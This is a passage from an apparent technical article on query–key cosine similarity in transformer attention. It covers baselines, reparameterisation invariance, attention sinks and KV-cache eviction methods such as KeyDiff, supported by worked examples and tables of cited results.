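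A baseline can shuffle either the words of the text or the recorded keys. Shuffling the words and running the model again produces new queries and keys, but the shuffled text is unlike anything the model was trained on. Shuffling the recorded keys among positions, without rotating them again to match their new positions, leaves the full set of cosines unchanged, so a histogram or maximum would be identical. This kind of shuffle is useful only for statistics that depend on which key belongs to which token, such as the average cosine between verbs and their subjects.

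Queries from unrelated texts usually make the best baseline for a claim about content. The researcher runs the model on several hundred other texts, records the query at the same position in each, and compares each query with the original key. The positions must match because RoPE rotates each query according to its position, and because the average cosine shifts as texts get longer, as Wertheimer and colleagues show.

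Suppose a head gives unrelated pairs an average cosine of −0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.08. A pair with a cosine of −0.05 is then 3.1 standard deviations above the baseline, even though its cosine is negative. If R² is 20, a key with that cosine receives about 150 times as much attention as a key of the same length at the baseline average. In another head, where unrelated pairs average 0.12, a cosine of 0.10 would not suggest that a pair is related.

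Unrelated texts still share much, including punctuation, frequent words and types of word. A head that matches any name with any other name would easily exceed a baseline whose substitute queries come mostly from ordinary words. To show that the head matches a name with an earlier mention of the same name, the researcher would need to take the substitute queries from other names.

An untrained model shows what the architecture and the analysis produce without learning. Godey and colleagues found that the queries and keys of an untrained layer were already unevenly spread, perhaps because of how its weights were initialised. A cosine similarity above this baseline shows that training made a difference, but not what the head learned. The baseline is therefore more useful alongside the comparison with unrelated texts than in place of it.

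### A worked case: how many directions do keys use?

Balasubramanian measured what share of the variation among a text's keys lies along their eight most important directions, after centring, and compared it with two baselines in nine GPT-2 and Pythia models. This measurement uses only keys, but choosing a baseline for it raises the same problems as for query-key cosine similarity. The table gives the results for the smallest and largest model of each family.

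| Model | Head dimension | Real keys | Shuffled baseline | Gaussian baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 64 | 0.774 | 0.514 | 0.294 |
| GPT-2 XL | 64 | 0.737 | 0.415 | 0.294 |
| Pythia 160M | 64 | 0.885 | 0.819 | 0.294 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 80 | 0.753 | 0.539 | 0.262 |

If keys were evenly spread in 64 dimensions, any eight directions would hold an eighth of the variation, or 0.125. The Gaussian baseline is more than twice as high because each text has only 128 tokens, and the top eight directions of a small sample always hold more than an eighth of its variation. If we compared the real keys with 0.125, we would mistake this sampling effect for something the model had learned.

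Pythia 160M has the highest share of the nine models. Its share exceeds its Gaussian baseline by 0.59 but its shuffled baseline by only 0.07, the smallest shuffled gap of the nine. GPT-2 XL has a lower share but exceeds its shuffled baseline by 0.32, the largest gap. The choice of baseline therefore reverses the order of these two models. Balasubramanian concludes that the result for Pythia 160M comes mostly from the overall distribution of its keys rather than the order of the tokens.

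That conclusion depends on what the shuffle changed. The paper describes it as permuting token positions within each text, but reordering a fixed set of keys can't change how they vary, so the share would have stayed at 0.885. The paper makes the same point about the graph networks it also studies. The shuffle must have changed the keys in some other way. If it reran the model on shuffled text, the result suggests that the choice of words matters more than their order. If it shuffled each coordinate separately, the result suggests that a few coordinates account for most of the variation. Papers that use a shuffled baseline should state what they shuffled and at what stage.

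The Gaussian baseline matches the mean and variance of the keys but ignores correlations between coordinates, so real keys could beat it just because their coordinates are correlated. Matching the full covariance wouldn't fix this, because the covariance determines the share being tested and the baseline would reproduce it almost automatically. Query–key cosines don't have this problem, because the separate covariances of the queries and keys contain no information about which query belongs with which key.

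### Effective dimension

A head's effective dimension can also be estimated from the directions in which its queries and keys vary. Suppose that the queries and keys are centred and vary independently along the same set of axes, and that axis i accounts for a share a_i of the variation in the queries and b_i of the variation in the keys. Then, approximately,

variance of the cosine = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_d b_d

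and the effective dimension is 1 divided by this sum. If every share is 1/d, the sum is 1/d and the effective dimension is d.

In Pythia 1.4B, which has a head dimension of 128, Balasubramanian found that eight directions accounted for 73% of the variation among keys. If the queries vary along the same axes in the same proportions, the effective dimension is at most about 15. Chance cosines then have a standard deviation of at least 0.26 instead of 0.088, and the middle 95% range from about −0.5 to 0.5. The samples were small, which exaggerates the concentration somewhat, so the real range is probably a little narrower.

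Measuring only the keys isn't enough, because concentrated keys widen the chance range only if the queries vary along the same directions. If the queries were just as concentrated but along eight different axes, the standard deviation of the cosine would be about 0.06, smaller than for evenly spread vectors.

Estimating the effective dimension also requires centring the vectors first. Wertheimer and colleagues use the stable rank, which divides the total squared length of a set of vectors by the part that lies along their main direction. In Llama 3 8B before RoPE, the main direction accounts for more than 75% of the total on average, which corresponds to a stable rank of about 1.3. But they measure length from the origin, so this figure mostly reflects the cluster's distance from the origin. That offset shifts the average cosine, and using 1.3 as the effective dimension would treat the shift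 as random spread.

RoPE spreads the vectors out, which raises their stable rank. Wertheimer and colleagues prove that, in the idealised case where all vectors are multiples of a single one, the stable rank rises by a factor of between 2 and d in very long texts. An effective dimension measured before RoPE therefore doesn't apply to cosines recorded after it, and one measured on short texts may not apply to long ones.

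The simple formula for the best match among many keys, √(2 ln(n) / d), fails at low effective dimensions. With 8,192 keys and an effective dimension of 15, it gives 1.10, which is above the maximum possible cosine of 1. The tighter limit for random directions gives 0.85, but it assumes the directions are spread evenly over exactly 15 dimensions, and real keys aren't. It is safer to take the highest cosine for each of several hundred queries from unrelated texts and use the distribution of those maxima as the baseline.

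## Why identical attention can come with different cosines

The baselines so far use the query and key coordinates given by the trained weights, but those coordinates are partly arbitrary. We can reparameterise a head, which means rewriting W_Q and W_K so that every pair of tokens keeps exactly the same attention score while most of the cosines change.

### Rewriting a head without changing its scores

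Take any invertible d × d matrix S. Multiply all of a head's queries by S and all its keys by the inverse of its transpose, written S⁻ᵀ. The two matrices cancel in every dot product:

(Sq) · (S⁻ᵀk) = qᵀ Sᵀ S⁻ᵀ k = q · k

Replacing W_Q with S W_Q and W_K with S⁻ᵀ W_K builds the change into the model. Any query bias must also be multiplied by S and any key bias by S⁻ᵀ, as Morrow (2026) shows in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*.

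The simplest rewrites stretch some coordinates of the queries and shrink the same coordinates of the keys. The table shows two of them applied to one query and two keys, with d = 2.

| Change to the query's coordinates | Query | Key A | Key B | Dot products | Cosine of A | Cosine of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 and 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| First doubled, second halved | (2, 0.5) | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
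| First halved, second doubled | (0.5, 2) | (2, 0) | (1, 0.25) | 1 and 1 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

The head divides its attention equally between A and B in all three rows, but B has the higher cosine in the first and third rows, and A does in the second.

Rotating the queries and keys together doesn't change their cosines, and neither does doubling every query and halving every key. The cosines can change only if S stretches some directions more than others. The matrix SᵀS describes this stretching and, apart from its overall scale, has d(d + 1)/2 − 1 free entries, or 8,255 for d = 128. If S stretches one direction at most r times as much as any other, it can raise or lower the absolute value of a query–key cosine by at most a factor of r. In the table, r is 4 and the largest change is a factor of 2.9.

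A theorem in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that if two attention layers without biases or RoPE compute the same function, their query and key weights can differ only by one such matrix per head and by the order of the heads. Nearly all possible weights meet the theorem's conditions.

Some compression tools rewrite models in this general way, moving scale from one weight matrix to its partner or rotating the model's internal vectors, without changing what the model computes (Kim, 2026, *Same Function, Different Gradients*).

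### What survives a rewrite

Rewriting the queries and keys with S preserves the sign of each query–key cosine and keeps a cosine of 0 at 0, because the dot product stays the same and norms are positive. If a pair's dot product is positive, S can be chosen to give that pair any cosine above 0, up to and including 1. The same S changes the head's other cosines too, so they can't all be set independently. Shifting the origin by adding one vector to all the keys can reverse a cosine's sign without affecting attention.

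The cosine between two keys can even change sign. The keys (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. Halving the first coordinate and doubling the second changes it to −0.88, and the opposite scaling changes it to +0.88. Both keys are multiplied by the same matrix, so the scaling doesn't cancel in their dot product. The same is true of two queries.

Cain (2026) tested the effect outside attention in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*. In two small image classifiers, Cain multiplied the hidden vectors by an invertible matrix and undid the change in the next layer. The predictions stayed the same, but the cosine between two hidden vectors changed by an average of 0.13 in one model and 0.05 in the other. Cain also compared each vector's ten nearest neighbours before and after. The average overlap was 0.72 in both models, which means that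 about 8.4 of the ten neighbours stayed and about 16% changed. Cain reads it as roughly 28% changing, but the overlap divides the shared neighbours by all those on either list, not by ten. The size of the effect depends on the matrix chosen, so these figures don't indicate how much cosines vary in practice.

### What RoPE leaves free

RoPE puts a rotation between the query and the key, which rules out most rewrites. The score at a distance of Δ tokens is qᵀ R(Δ) k / √d, where R(Δ) is the rotation, and a rewrite has to preserve this score at every distance. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) work out which rewrites do so in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. At distance 0 there is no rotation, so if the queries are multiplied by S, the keys must still be multiplied by S⁻ᵀ. At other distances, the two matrices cancel only if S commutes with the rotation. Because each pair of coordinates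 rotates at its own frequency, S can't mix different pairs. Within a pair, it can only rotate both coordinates together and rescale them by the same factor. Tran and colleagues prove that, in general, no other rewrites are possible.

With d = 128, this leaves 64 angles and 64 scales. Neither the angles nor an overall scale affects the cosines, so 63 numbers can still change the cosines, down from 8,255.

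An earlier example had the query (1, 0, 3, 0) and the key (3, 0, 1, 0), whose cosine can't exceed 0.6 at any distance. That limit comes from the coordinates. If we multiply the query's first pair by √3 and divide its second by √3, then do the reverse to the key, both vectors become (1.73, 0, 1.73, 0). Before rotation, their dot product is still 6, but their cosine is now 1. Their score is the same as before at every distance.

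Two things do stay fixed: the angle between query and key within each pair, and that pair's contribution to the score. Splitting a score by frequency is therefore safe. The same facts yield a version of the cosine that no rescaling can change:

(q · k) / (sum over pairs of ‖q_f‖‖k_f‖)

This measure is an average of the cosines within the pairs, each weighted by the product of the query and key lengths in that pair. It lies between −1 and 1, and its absolute value is the largest absolute value that the ordinary cosine of that query and key can reach under any allowed rescaling. For independent Gaussian coordinates with d = 128, its standard deviation is about 0.11, compared with 0.088 for the ordinary cosine. It still leaves out most of the effect of key length, so it can't replace the attention score for ranking keys.

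If a model leaves some coordinates unrotated, those coordinates can still be mixed freely with one another. Pairs that rotate very slowly can be mixed almost as freely. In Llama 3, the slowest pair turns by only about 1 degree over 8,192 tokens, so mixing the few slowest pairs with one another would hardly affect the scores in a text of that length.

Query heads that share a key head must also share the same S. *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* (2025) aligns the weights of two models before combining them, and because of this constraint it looks for a single rotation for each key head and all its query heads.

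### The same problem in recommender systems

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) drew attention to this problem in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* They studied matrix factorisation, which gives each user and each item a vector and predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. Users correspond to queries and items to keys.

Training usually adds a penalty that discourages large weights. If the penalty depends only on the product of the two weight matrices, you can stretch any coordinate of the user vectors and shrink it by the same factor in the item vectors without changing the predictions or the penalty. Steck and colleagues give an example in which the vectors have as many coordinates as there are items. One rescaling gives every item vector length 1 and makes the cosine between any two different items exactly 0. Because the item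 vectors have equal length, the cosines between a user and the items rank the items exactly as the model does. Under another rescaling, the predictions are identical but the cosines can rank the items differently from the model.

The paper also reports a simulation of 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups, with 50 coordinates per vector. Three reasonable rescalings of the same trained model produced very different patterns of similarity between items.

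The cosines are unique if the penalty instead applies to the user vectors and the item vectors separately. Stretching a coordinate then increases one penalty and reduces the other, and only one way of dividing the scale between them minimizes the total. The only remaining freedom is rotation, which doesn't change cosines. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines are also the best measure of similarity in meaning.

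### Does ordinary training fix the coordinates?

Language models often train with weight decay, which shrinks W_Q and W_K separately and so resembles the second penalty. Among all the versions of a head without RoPE that give the same scores, the sum of squared weights is smallest when

W_Q W_Qᵀ = W_K W_Kᵀ

*Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (2026) calls this property balancedness and derives the balanced form from the product of the two matrices. Only rotations preserve balancedness, so an exactly balanced model would have unique cosines.

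Real training does not guarantee this. With infinitely small gradient steps and no weight decay, the difference between the two sides of the equation would stay at its initial value. But many language models are trained with AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. *The Gradient Difference Induced by Detaching the Denominator in QK Normalization* (2026) derives a similar conservation law for W_Q and a learned multiplier, and notes that it fails under AdamW. In small experiments, Morrow found that training can move weights partly in directions that have no first-order effect on the scores. A trained model's cosines can therefore depend on the optimiser and the initial weights as well as on the function it learned.

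Kim found that paired weight matrices in eight public models had slightly unequal norms. Equalising them would require multiplying one matrix by a number between 0.837 and 1.077 and dividing the other by the same number. Such uniform scaling doesn't affect cosines. Stretching some directions more than others does, but these figures don't measure that.

### Normalising during training

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026), a reply to Steck and colleagues, accepts their mathematics but attributes the problem to using a measure that ignores length on a model trained with dot products. If every item vector must have length 1 throughout training, the coordinates can't be stretched freely, because stretching would change the lengths. Normalising the vectors only after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary stretching has already changed their directions.

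The proof wrongly assumes that a rescaling can keep every vector at length 1 only if the vectors are all zero in the rescaled coordinates. Lengthening one coordinate can make up for shortening another. For example, (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) have a cosine of 0. Multiplying the first coordinate by 1.22 and the second by 0.71 keeps both lengths at 1 but raises the cosine to 0.5. The conclusion still holds if the vectors are numerous and varied enough. Ruling out every unequal stretching takes d(d + 1)/2 vectors in general position, or 8,256 for d = 128, and a language model produces far more than that.

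For attention, Bouhsine's argument applies only to heads that normalise their vectors as part of the computation. This includes QUEST, which fixes every key at length 1, but not Llama 3 or Qwen2.5. A head that normalises both vectors and multiplies the result by one learned number also has well-defined cosines, because moving that number from the queries to the keys doesn't change any angles.

Qwen 3 and the small models in *Shortcut Before Circuit* learn separate gains for queries and keys in every coordinate. Without RoPE, the score depends only on the product of the two gains in each coordinate, so doubling one and halving the other in one coordinate can change the cosine without changing the score. With RoPE, both coordinates of a pair must be scaled by the same factor. This leaves 63 free numbers that affect cosines when d = 128, as many as in a model with RoPE and no normalisation.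 Cosines recorded before the gains are applied avoid this problem, but they leave out part of what determines the score.

Moving gains from the keys to the query can be useful. In an earlier example without RoPE, the query was (1, 1) and the three normalised keys had gains of 2 and 0.5 on their two coordinates. Moving those gains to the query changes it to (2, 0.5) and makes the keys equal in length again.

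| Key | Dot product | Cosine with gains on the keys | Cosine with gains on the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.83 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| B | 2.50 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| C | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.24 |

The cosines in the last column rank the keys in the same order as the head does. With RoPE, you can move the key gains completely only if the two gains in each pair are equal.

### A fact about the weights or about the model?

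Yao and colleagues conclude that if two sets of weights compute the same function but give a quantity different values, that quantity describes the weights and not the function. This applies to cosines between queries and keys, with or without RoPE. It also applies to comparisons with random vectors, because unequal stretching turns evenly spread directions into unevenly spread ones. Yao and colleagues criticize the KeyDiff paper on the same grounds.

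This criticism doesn't apply to cosines between vectors recorded in the residual stream, because rewriting a head's queries and keys doesn't change the residual stream.

One objection is that training produces one set of weights, and the angles in those weights are a fact about the model people actually use. Yao and colleagues agree, but say this is a fact about the weights together with the training that produced them. Anyone who wants to generalise must show that the angles stay stable across random seeds and training runs, which they think researchers rarely do.

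Given this answer, cosine still has a legitimate but narrower use. An engineer can use cosines to choose keys in one model as long as the method works there, but a claim that heads in general match names by direction needs evidence from beyond that model. The cosines between average queries and average keys are strongly negative in both Llama 3.1 and Ministral 3, which is some evidence that training tends towards a particular geometry. Repeated training runs of one model would be stronger evidence, and Qwen3 doesn't show the same pattern.

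### Measures that avoid the problem

The most direct remedy is to use the product W_Qᵀ W_K, which stays the same under every rewrite. For a query token with stream vector x and a key token with stream vector y, the dot product without RoPE is xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K y. With RoPE, the rotation R(Δ) goes between the two matrices.

*Spectral Query-Key Product Weight Steering for Training-Free VLM Hallucination Mitigation* (2026) uses this product to edit models that process images and text. The method combines each query head with its key head, weakens the strongest components of the product, and writes the edit into W_Q alone because other query heads share the same key weights.

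A researcher who still wants a cosine can compute one in the residual stream, between x and W_Qᵀ k. Without RoPE, the dot product of these vectors is q · k, and W_Qᵀ k is the same for every version of the head, so the cosine is too. Steck and colleagues similarly suggest mapping vectors back to the original space before taking cosines. If x is spread evenly across directions, the chance baseline depends on the width of the residual stream rather than the head dimension.

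Scores also work better than cosines for the comparison with unrelated texts. If you measure how many standard deviations a pair's score lies above the mean score of unrelated queries with the same key, the result doesn't depend on the coordinates. To compare two keys, Yao and colleagues propose the average squared difference between the keys' dot products with the model's actual queries, which doesn't depend on the coordinates either.

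### Choosing balanced coordinates

Another remedy is to convert every head to a standard set of coordinates before measuring. For heads without RoPE, Morrow gives a method based on the singular value decomposition, which writes the product of the two weight matrices as a set of matched directions, each with a strength. The method splits each strength equally, scaling the query and key directions by its square root. If the strengths are all different, only the order and signs of the coordinates can still vary, and neither affects cosines.

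*PAC--Bayes Bounds on Quotient Parameter Spaces* (2026) uses a simpler method that equalises the query and key weights in each coordinate separately. Without RoPE, this isn't enough to make the cosines unique, because the result depends on which axes the head started with. With RoPE, the same idea works if it treats each pair as a unit. Multiply pair f of the queries by

s_f = √(‖W_K,f‖ / ‖W_Q,f‖)

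and divide pair f of the keys by the same number. Here ‖W_K,f‖ is the square root of the sum of squared weights in the two rows of W_K that produce the pair, and ‖W_Q,f‖ is the same for W_Q. If several query heads share the key head, the sum for W_Q should include all of them.

Balancing makes cosines comparable between rewritten copies of a model, but it is a convention. Balancing the recorded vectors instead of the weights would be just as reasonable and would give different cosines. Cain describes another option, whitening, which rescales vectors so that they vary equally in all directions. In attention without RoPE, whitening the queries determines how the keys must be transformed to keep the scores the same, so you generally can't whiten both without changing the scores.

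### Reporting how much the cosine varies

Kim's procedure is useful here, although Kim applies it to gradients, which measure how much a model's loss responds to each weight. Kim rewrites a model, checks that its outputs are unchanged, and then repeats the measurement and any decision based on it. In one case, Kim used gradients to choose 15% of the attention heads to remove from two versions of a text classifier that made identical predictions. Afterwards, one version was right 50.9% of the time and the other 94.8%.

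Kim's rewrites of queries and keys scale each head uniformly, so they wouldn't change any cosines. A test for cosines in a model with RoPE needs a different scale for each pair of coordinates. If the scales range from 0.8 to 1.25, a cosine can change by at most a factor of 1.56, so a value of 0.30 would stay between 0.19 and 0.47. The range of scales is a choice, so the report should state it. If the ranking of two heads or two keys reverses within a modest range, the comparison should use attention scores.

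### Bento's invariant

The measure of positional sensitivity that Bento calls ρ shows what a coordinate-free quantity can look like. It is

ρ = average over Δ of ‖W_Qᵀ (R(Δ) − I) W_K‖² / ‖W_Qᵀ W_K‖²

where I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and the norm squares and adds up all the entries of a matrix. Every allowed rewrite of the head leaves the numerator (the position term) and the denominator (the content term) unchanged.

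In trained models, the strongest induction heads also had low ρ. The top ten were all among the 7% of heads with the lowest ρ in TinyLlama, though only among the lowest 30% in Mistral 7B. Bento then adjusted RoPE in Mistral 7B with YaRN, a method for handling longer texts. On short texts, perplexity rose from 7.6 to 19.4 when the adjustment applied to all heads, but only to 12.9 when it applied to the half with the highest ρ. Bento did not test a random half of the heads, so some of the benefit may come from changing fewer of them.

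In *Ghost in the Transformer*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) detect copied models with a fingerprint that includes a related quantity, the singular values of the product of the query and key weights. On a scale from 0 to 1, the fingerprint gave rescaled and reordered copies of Llama 2 7B a similarity of 0.98 to the original. Another method that uses only the weights gave them 0.60 and 0.39.

Both ρ and the singular values can depend on arbitrary choices. Bento notes that adding a constant to all of a query's scores can change ρ without changing attention. Many models also apply learned gains to the stream just before W_Q and W_K. Moving these gains into the matrices leaves the model's function unchanged but can change both ρ and the singular values, so researchers should do this before computing either.

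## What direction and length each explain: attention sinks and cache eviction

Researchers have measured key length and query–key cosine separately when studying attention sinks and when choosing which keys to drop from a full KV cache. In both cases, the tokens that receive the most attention often have short keys. A short key can receive the most attention because it points towards the query, or because the longer keys around it point away from the query.

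### Short keys that attract attention

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, measured the first token's key in Llama 3 8B after RoPE. From an early layer onwards, its norm was much smaller than the average for other tokens' keys. Its cosine with the queries was much higher than that of the other keys, so it received the largest attention scores despite its small norm.

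A made-up example shows the separate effects of direction and length. In a head with d = 128, a query has norm 15. The first token's key and 1,000 other keys all have norm 15 and a cosine of −0.2 with the query.

| Norm of first key | Cosine of first key | Attention score | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.2 | −3.98 | 0.1% |
| 4 | −0.2 | −1.06 | 1.8% |
| 15 | 0.5 | 9.94 | 99.9% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.65 | 43% |

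In the top row, the first key is like all the others. Turning it towards the query raises its share of attention to 99.9%. Shortening it raises its share when it points away from the query, but cuts its share by more than half when it points towards the query. A sink like the one in the bottom row therefore gets its large share because of its direction, despite its short length.

In *SinkRouter*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) found short first-token keys in later models too, including Llama 3.1 8B. These keys cluster tightly, away from the keys of ordinary tokens. The first token's value vector is close to zero, so a head that attends mostly to this token adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

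Liu and colleagues infer that direction is probably the main cause, because the key is too short for its length to explain the attention. But a very short key can take most of the attention if the other keys score negatively. If the 1,000 other keys in the example had a cosine of −0.5, each would score −9.9, and a first key of almost zero length would take 95% of the attention whatever its direction. The cosines that Gu and colleagues measured are stronger evidence because they show the alignment directly.

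*SinkRouter* uses the cosine to speed up text generation. For each group of query heads that share a key head, it averages the cosines between the current queries and the first token's key. If the average exceeds a threshold, it skips the rest of the cache for that group and sets the output to zero. This makes generation up to twice as fast with 512,000 tokens of context. The threshold has to change with the length of the text, so no fixed cosine value identifies a sink at every length.

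### Why the first token's key hardly varies

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains why the first token's key barely changes from text to text in Llama and Qwen models, even though the token itself does. One or two early feed-forward blocks, the parts of a layer that process each token separately, add very large values, sometimes in the thousands, to a few coordinates of the first token's stream vector. The ratios between these values are almost fixed.

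The cause is the token's position. The first token can attend only to itself, so each early attention layer applies the same linear transformation to it in every text. These transformations push the token towards the direction that triggers the large values. In the seven models tested, more than 98% of vocabulary items triggered the large values in first position. They rarely did so later in a text, though full stops and line breaks sometimes do.

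Each layer normalises the stream vector before computing queries and keys, and the large coordinates dominate the result. For example, if one of a vector's 4,096 coordinates is 1,000, another is 500 and the rest are about 1 in size, normalisation changes them to 57, 29 and about 0.06. Two tokens that share the large values but have unrelated small ones have a cosine of 0.997. W_K turns these nearly identical inputs into nearly identical keys. Sun and colleagues find that these keys usually occupy only one or two dimensions.

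This also explains how the first token can have a short key despite its exceptionally long stream vector. Normalisation removes the difference in length, so the key's length depends on how strongly the layer's gains and W_K scale those few coordinates.

A nearly constant key becomes a sink only in heads whose queries lie closer to it than to the other keys. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with t-SNE plots. t-SNE keeps near neighbours together but distorts larger distances, so the plots can't show how closely the queries and the key align.

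They also trained models with seven billion parameters from scratch to test whether sinks depend on the large values. The table gives the largest value in the stream and the share of heads with a sink.

| Normalisation | Largest value | Heads with a sink |
|---|---|---|
| Before each block (standard) | 3,818 | 46.0% |
| Before and after each block | 520 | 44.7% |
| A bounded function applied to each coordinate | 153 | 61.0% |

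Sinks remained in all three models, so the large values are not the only way to produce a stable key. Head dimension mattered more. With the total number of query coordinates held fixed, sinks appeared in 11% of heads when there were 512 heads of 8 coordinates and in 46% when there were 32 heads of 128. Sun and colleagues attribute this to larger heads having more room to separate sink keys from the rest.

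### A match that does not depend on meaning

Gu and colleagues tested whether the sink depends on the text's meaning. They counted the heads in which the first of 64 tokens received more than 30% of the attention on average. In Llama 3 8B, 99% of heads met this threshold with ordinary text and 91% with random tokens. None did when the text was one token repeated 64 times. Every position then has the same stream vector, so the first key no longer stands out.

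Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, changed parts of the small GPT-2 model while it ran. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding instead of using RoPE, and it adds a learned bias to every query. The table shows the attention to the first position from tokens in the second half of a 40-token text, averaged over heads in the layers where sinks are strong.

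| Change to the model | Attention to first position |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 56.1% |
| Set all query biases to zero | 25.1% |
| Give the first position the second position's vector | 1.7% |

Removing the first token's identity made almost no difference, while removing its position nearly eliminated the sink. Ran-Milo and colleagues also computed what each position vector contributes to the keys. The first position's contribution has a high positive cosine with the query bias, while most of the others have negative cosines. Because the bias is the same in every query, it gives the first key an advantage that doesn't depend on the words in the text. This advantage is part of the key preference in the earlier split of the score.

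The details don't carry over to Llama 3, which has neither query biases nor learned position vectors. Ran-Milo and colleagues stress that other architectures must produce their sinks in other ways. In both models, though, many different queries align with a key that barely depends on the text.

A high cosine between a query and the first token's key therefore explains arithmetically why the head attended there, but it isn't evidence that the two tokens have anything in common. One can test this by replacing the first token with an unrelated one and measuring again. If the cosine hardly changes, the match doesn't depend on the first token's content.

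The sink key's norm and the size of its cosine both depend on the coordinates of the trained weights. Suppose the sink key in the bottom row of the first table lies entirely in one RoPE pair, and the query's part in that pair points the same way. Multiplying that pair by 4 in all keys and dividing it by 4 in all queries leaves every attention score unchanged, but it raises the sink key's norm from 4 to 16 and lowers its cosine from 0.5 to 0.14. The norm of an ordinary key with its length spread evenly over the pairs rises only from 15 to about 17. The sink key's cosine is still positive and the other keys' cosines are still negative, so the difference in sign is the safer finding to report.

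### Keeping the shortest keys

Devoto, Zhao and colleagues (2024) noticed that in Llama 2 7B, tokens with high attention, such as the start marker and full stops, tend to have short keys. Their paper, *A Simple and Effective L2 Norm-Based Strategy for KV Cache Compression*, therefore proposes dropping the longest keys when the cache is full.

They tested it on a version of Llama 2 7B adapted to long texts. With half of the keys dropped, the model still found a sentence hidden in a long document 99% of the time. In a simpler test, it found a passkey without errors with 90% of the keys dropped. Keeping the longest keys instead of the shortest reduced accuracy to almost zero in both tests, and dropping keys at random gave results in between. In the first two layers, norm and attention are only weakly related, so by default the method drops no keys there.

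In *Q-Filters*, Godey and colleagues explain the rule by the negative cosines that keys in most heads have with the average query. If u is a unit vector along the average query, a key's average dot product over many queries is approximately

κ × (k · u) = κ × ‖k‖ × cos(k, u)

where κ is a positive constant for the head. If all keys had the same negative cosine with u, the shortest would have the highest average score.

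Godey and colleagues call the norm a looser estimate because keys differ in their cosine with u. A key of norm 10 with a cosine of −0.5 has a projection of −5 along u, while a key of norm 12 with a cosine of −0.3 has a projection of −3.6. The longer key scores higher on average, but the norm rule would drop it first.

The rule also keeps sinks because their keys are short, but a sink key points towards the queries, so its shortness lowers its attention. Devoto and colleagues suspected that direction was involved. They found that short keys have a few large coordinates and many near zero. Setting the large ones to zero changed the attention pattern markedly, while setting random coordinates to zero did not. In their account, the norm is a proxy for alignment with a direction that many queries share.

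### How KeyDiff chooses keys

KeyDiff also ranks keys without looking at any query, but it uses their directions. It works on each key head separately:

1. The model reads the next block of 128 tokens and adds their keys and values to the cache.
2. If the cache now exceeds its budget, KeyDiff averages all the keys in it.
3. It computes the cosine between each key and this average.
4. It drops the keys with the highest cosines, along with their values, until the cache fits.

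The idea behind this is to keep keys that differ from the others. Comparing every key with every other would be slow, but the average makes this unnecessary. If m is the average of n keys after scaling each to length 1, then the sum of a key's cosines with all n keys is

n × ‖m‖ × cos(k, m)

The first two factors are the same for every key, so ranking keys by their cosine with m gives the same order as ranking them by the sum. The experiments average the keys at their original lengths, and the results differ from those of the full pairwise method by at most 0.33 points.

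The *KeyDiff* paper evaluates the rule on LongBench, a set of long-input tasks that includes question answering, summarisation and coding. The table gives average scores for Llama 3.1 8B, which gets 49.7 with a full cache. H2O, TOVA and SnapKV choose which keys to keep by the attention the keys have received. H2O sums this attention over queries, TOVA uses only the latest query, and SnapKV uses a window of recent queries.

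| Keys kept | H2O | TOVA | SnapKV | Shortest keys | KeyDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 15.3 | 34.4 | 38.5 | 27.5 | 45.1 |
| 4,096 | 24.8 | 41.1 | 44.5 | 40.1 | 48.1 |
| 6,144 | 33.4 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 45.2 | 49.2 |
| 8,192 | 38.4 | 47.2 | 48.1 | 47.6 | 49.6 |

KeyDiff scores highest at every cache size, and its lead is largest when the cache is small. The gaps narrow at 8,192 keys partly because about half of the inputs fit in the cache and need no eviction. KeyDiff and the norm rule, which both ignore queries, differ most on a task that requires finding the passage a summary describes. With a cache of 2,048 keys, KeyDiff scores 96 on this task and the norm rule scores 18.

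KeyDiff's advantage is less consistent in other models. In Qwen2.5 7B, SnapKV beats KeyDiff with a cache of 2,048 keys (26.9 against 23.8) and narrowly with 4,096, while KeyDiff is slightly ahead with larger caches.

The paper also replaces the cosine in step 3 with two other measures, using Llama 3.2 3B, which scores 42.7 with a full cache.

| Keys kept | Cosine | Dot product | Euclidean distance | Shortest keys |
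|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 35.1 | 30.1 | 13.7 | 22.2 |
| 4,096 | 40.3 | 38.0 | 21.1 | 30.1 |
| 6,144 | 41.9 | 41.1 | 25.9 | 35.6 |
| 8,192 | 42.4 | 42.2 | 29.5 | 38.9 |

Cosine similarity does best even though it ignores each key's magnitude. This suggests that magnitude isn't needed for choosing keys, although the paper concludes that direction and magnitude both matter. Euclidean distance probably does badly because long keys tend to lie far from the average, so the rule keeps many of the keys that Devoto and colleagues found least useful.

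These comparisons are between keys and an average key, so they don't show that cosine is the better measure between a query and a key, where the head itself uses the dot product.

### Testing KeyDiff's explanation

The paper explains the rule in two steps: a key that receives a lot of attention must point towards the query, and a key that points towards the query must differ from the average key. Its Lemma 3.1 is meant to establish the first step. For a key with a share w of the attention, among a very large number of keys, it states

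cos(k, q) ≥ −ln(1 − w) / 2M − 1

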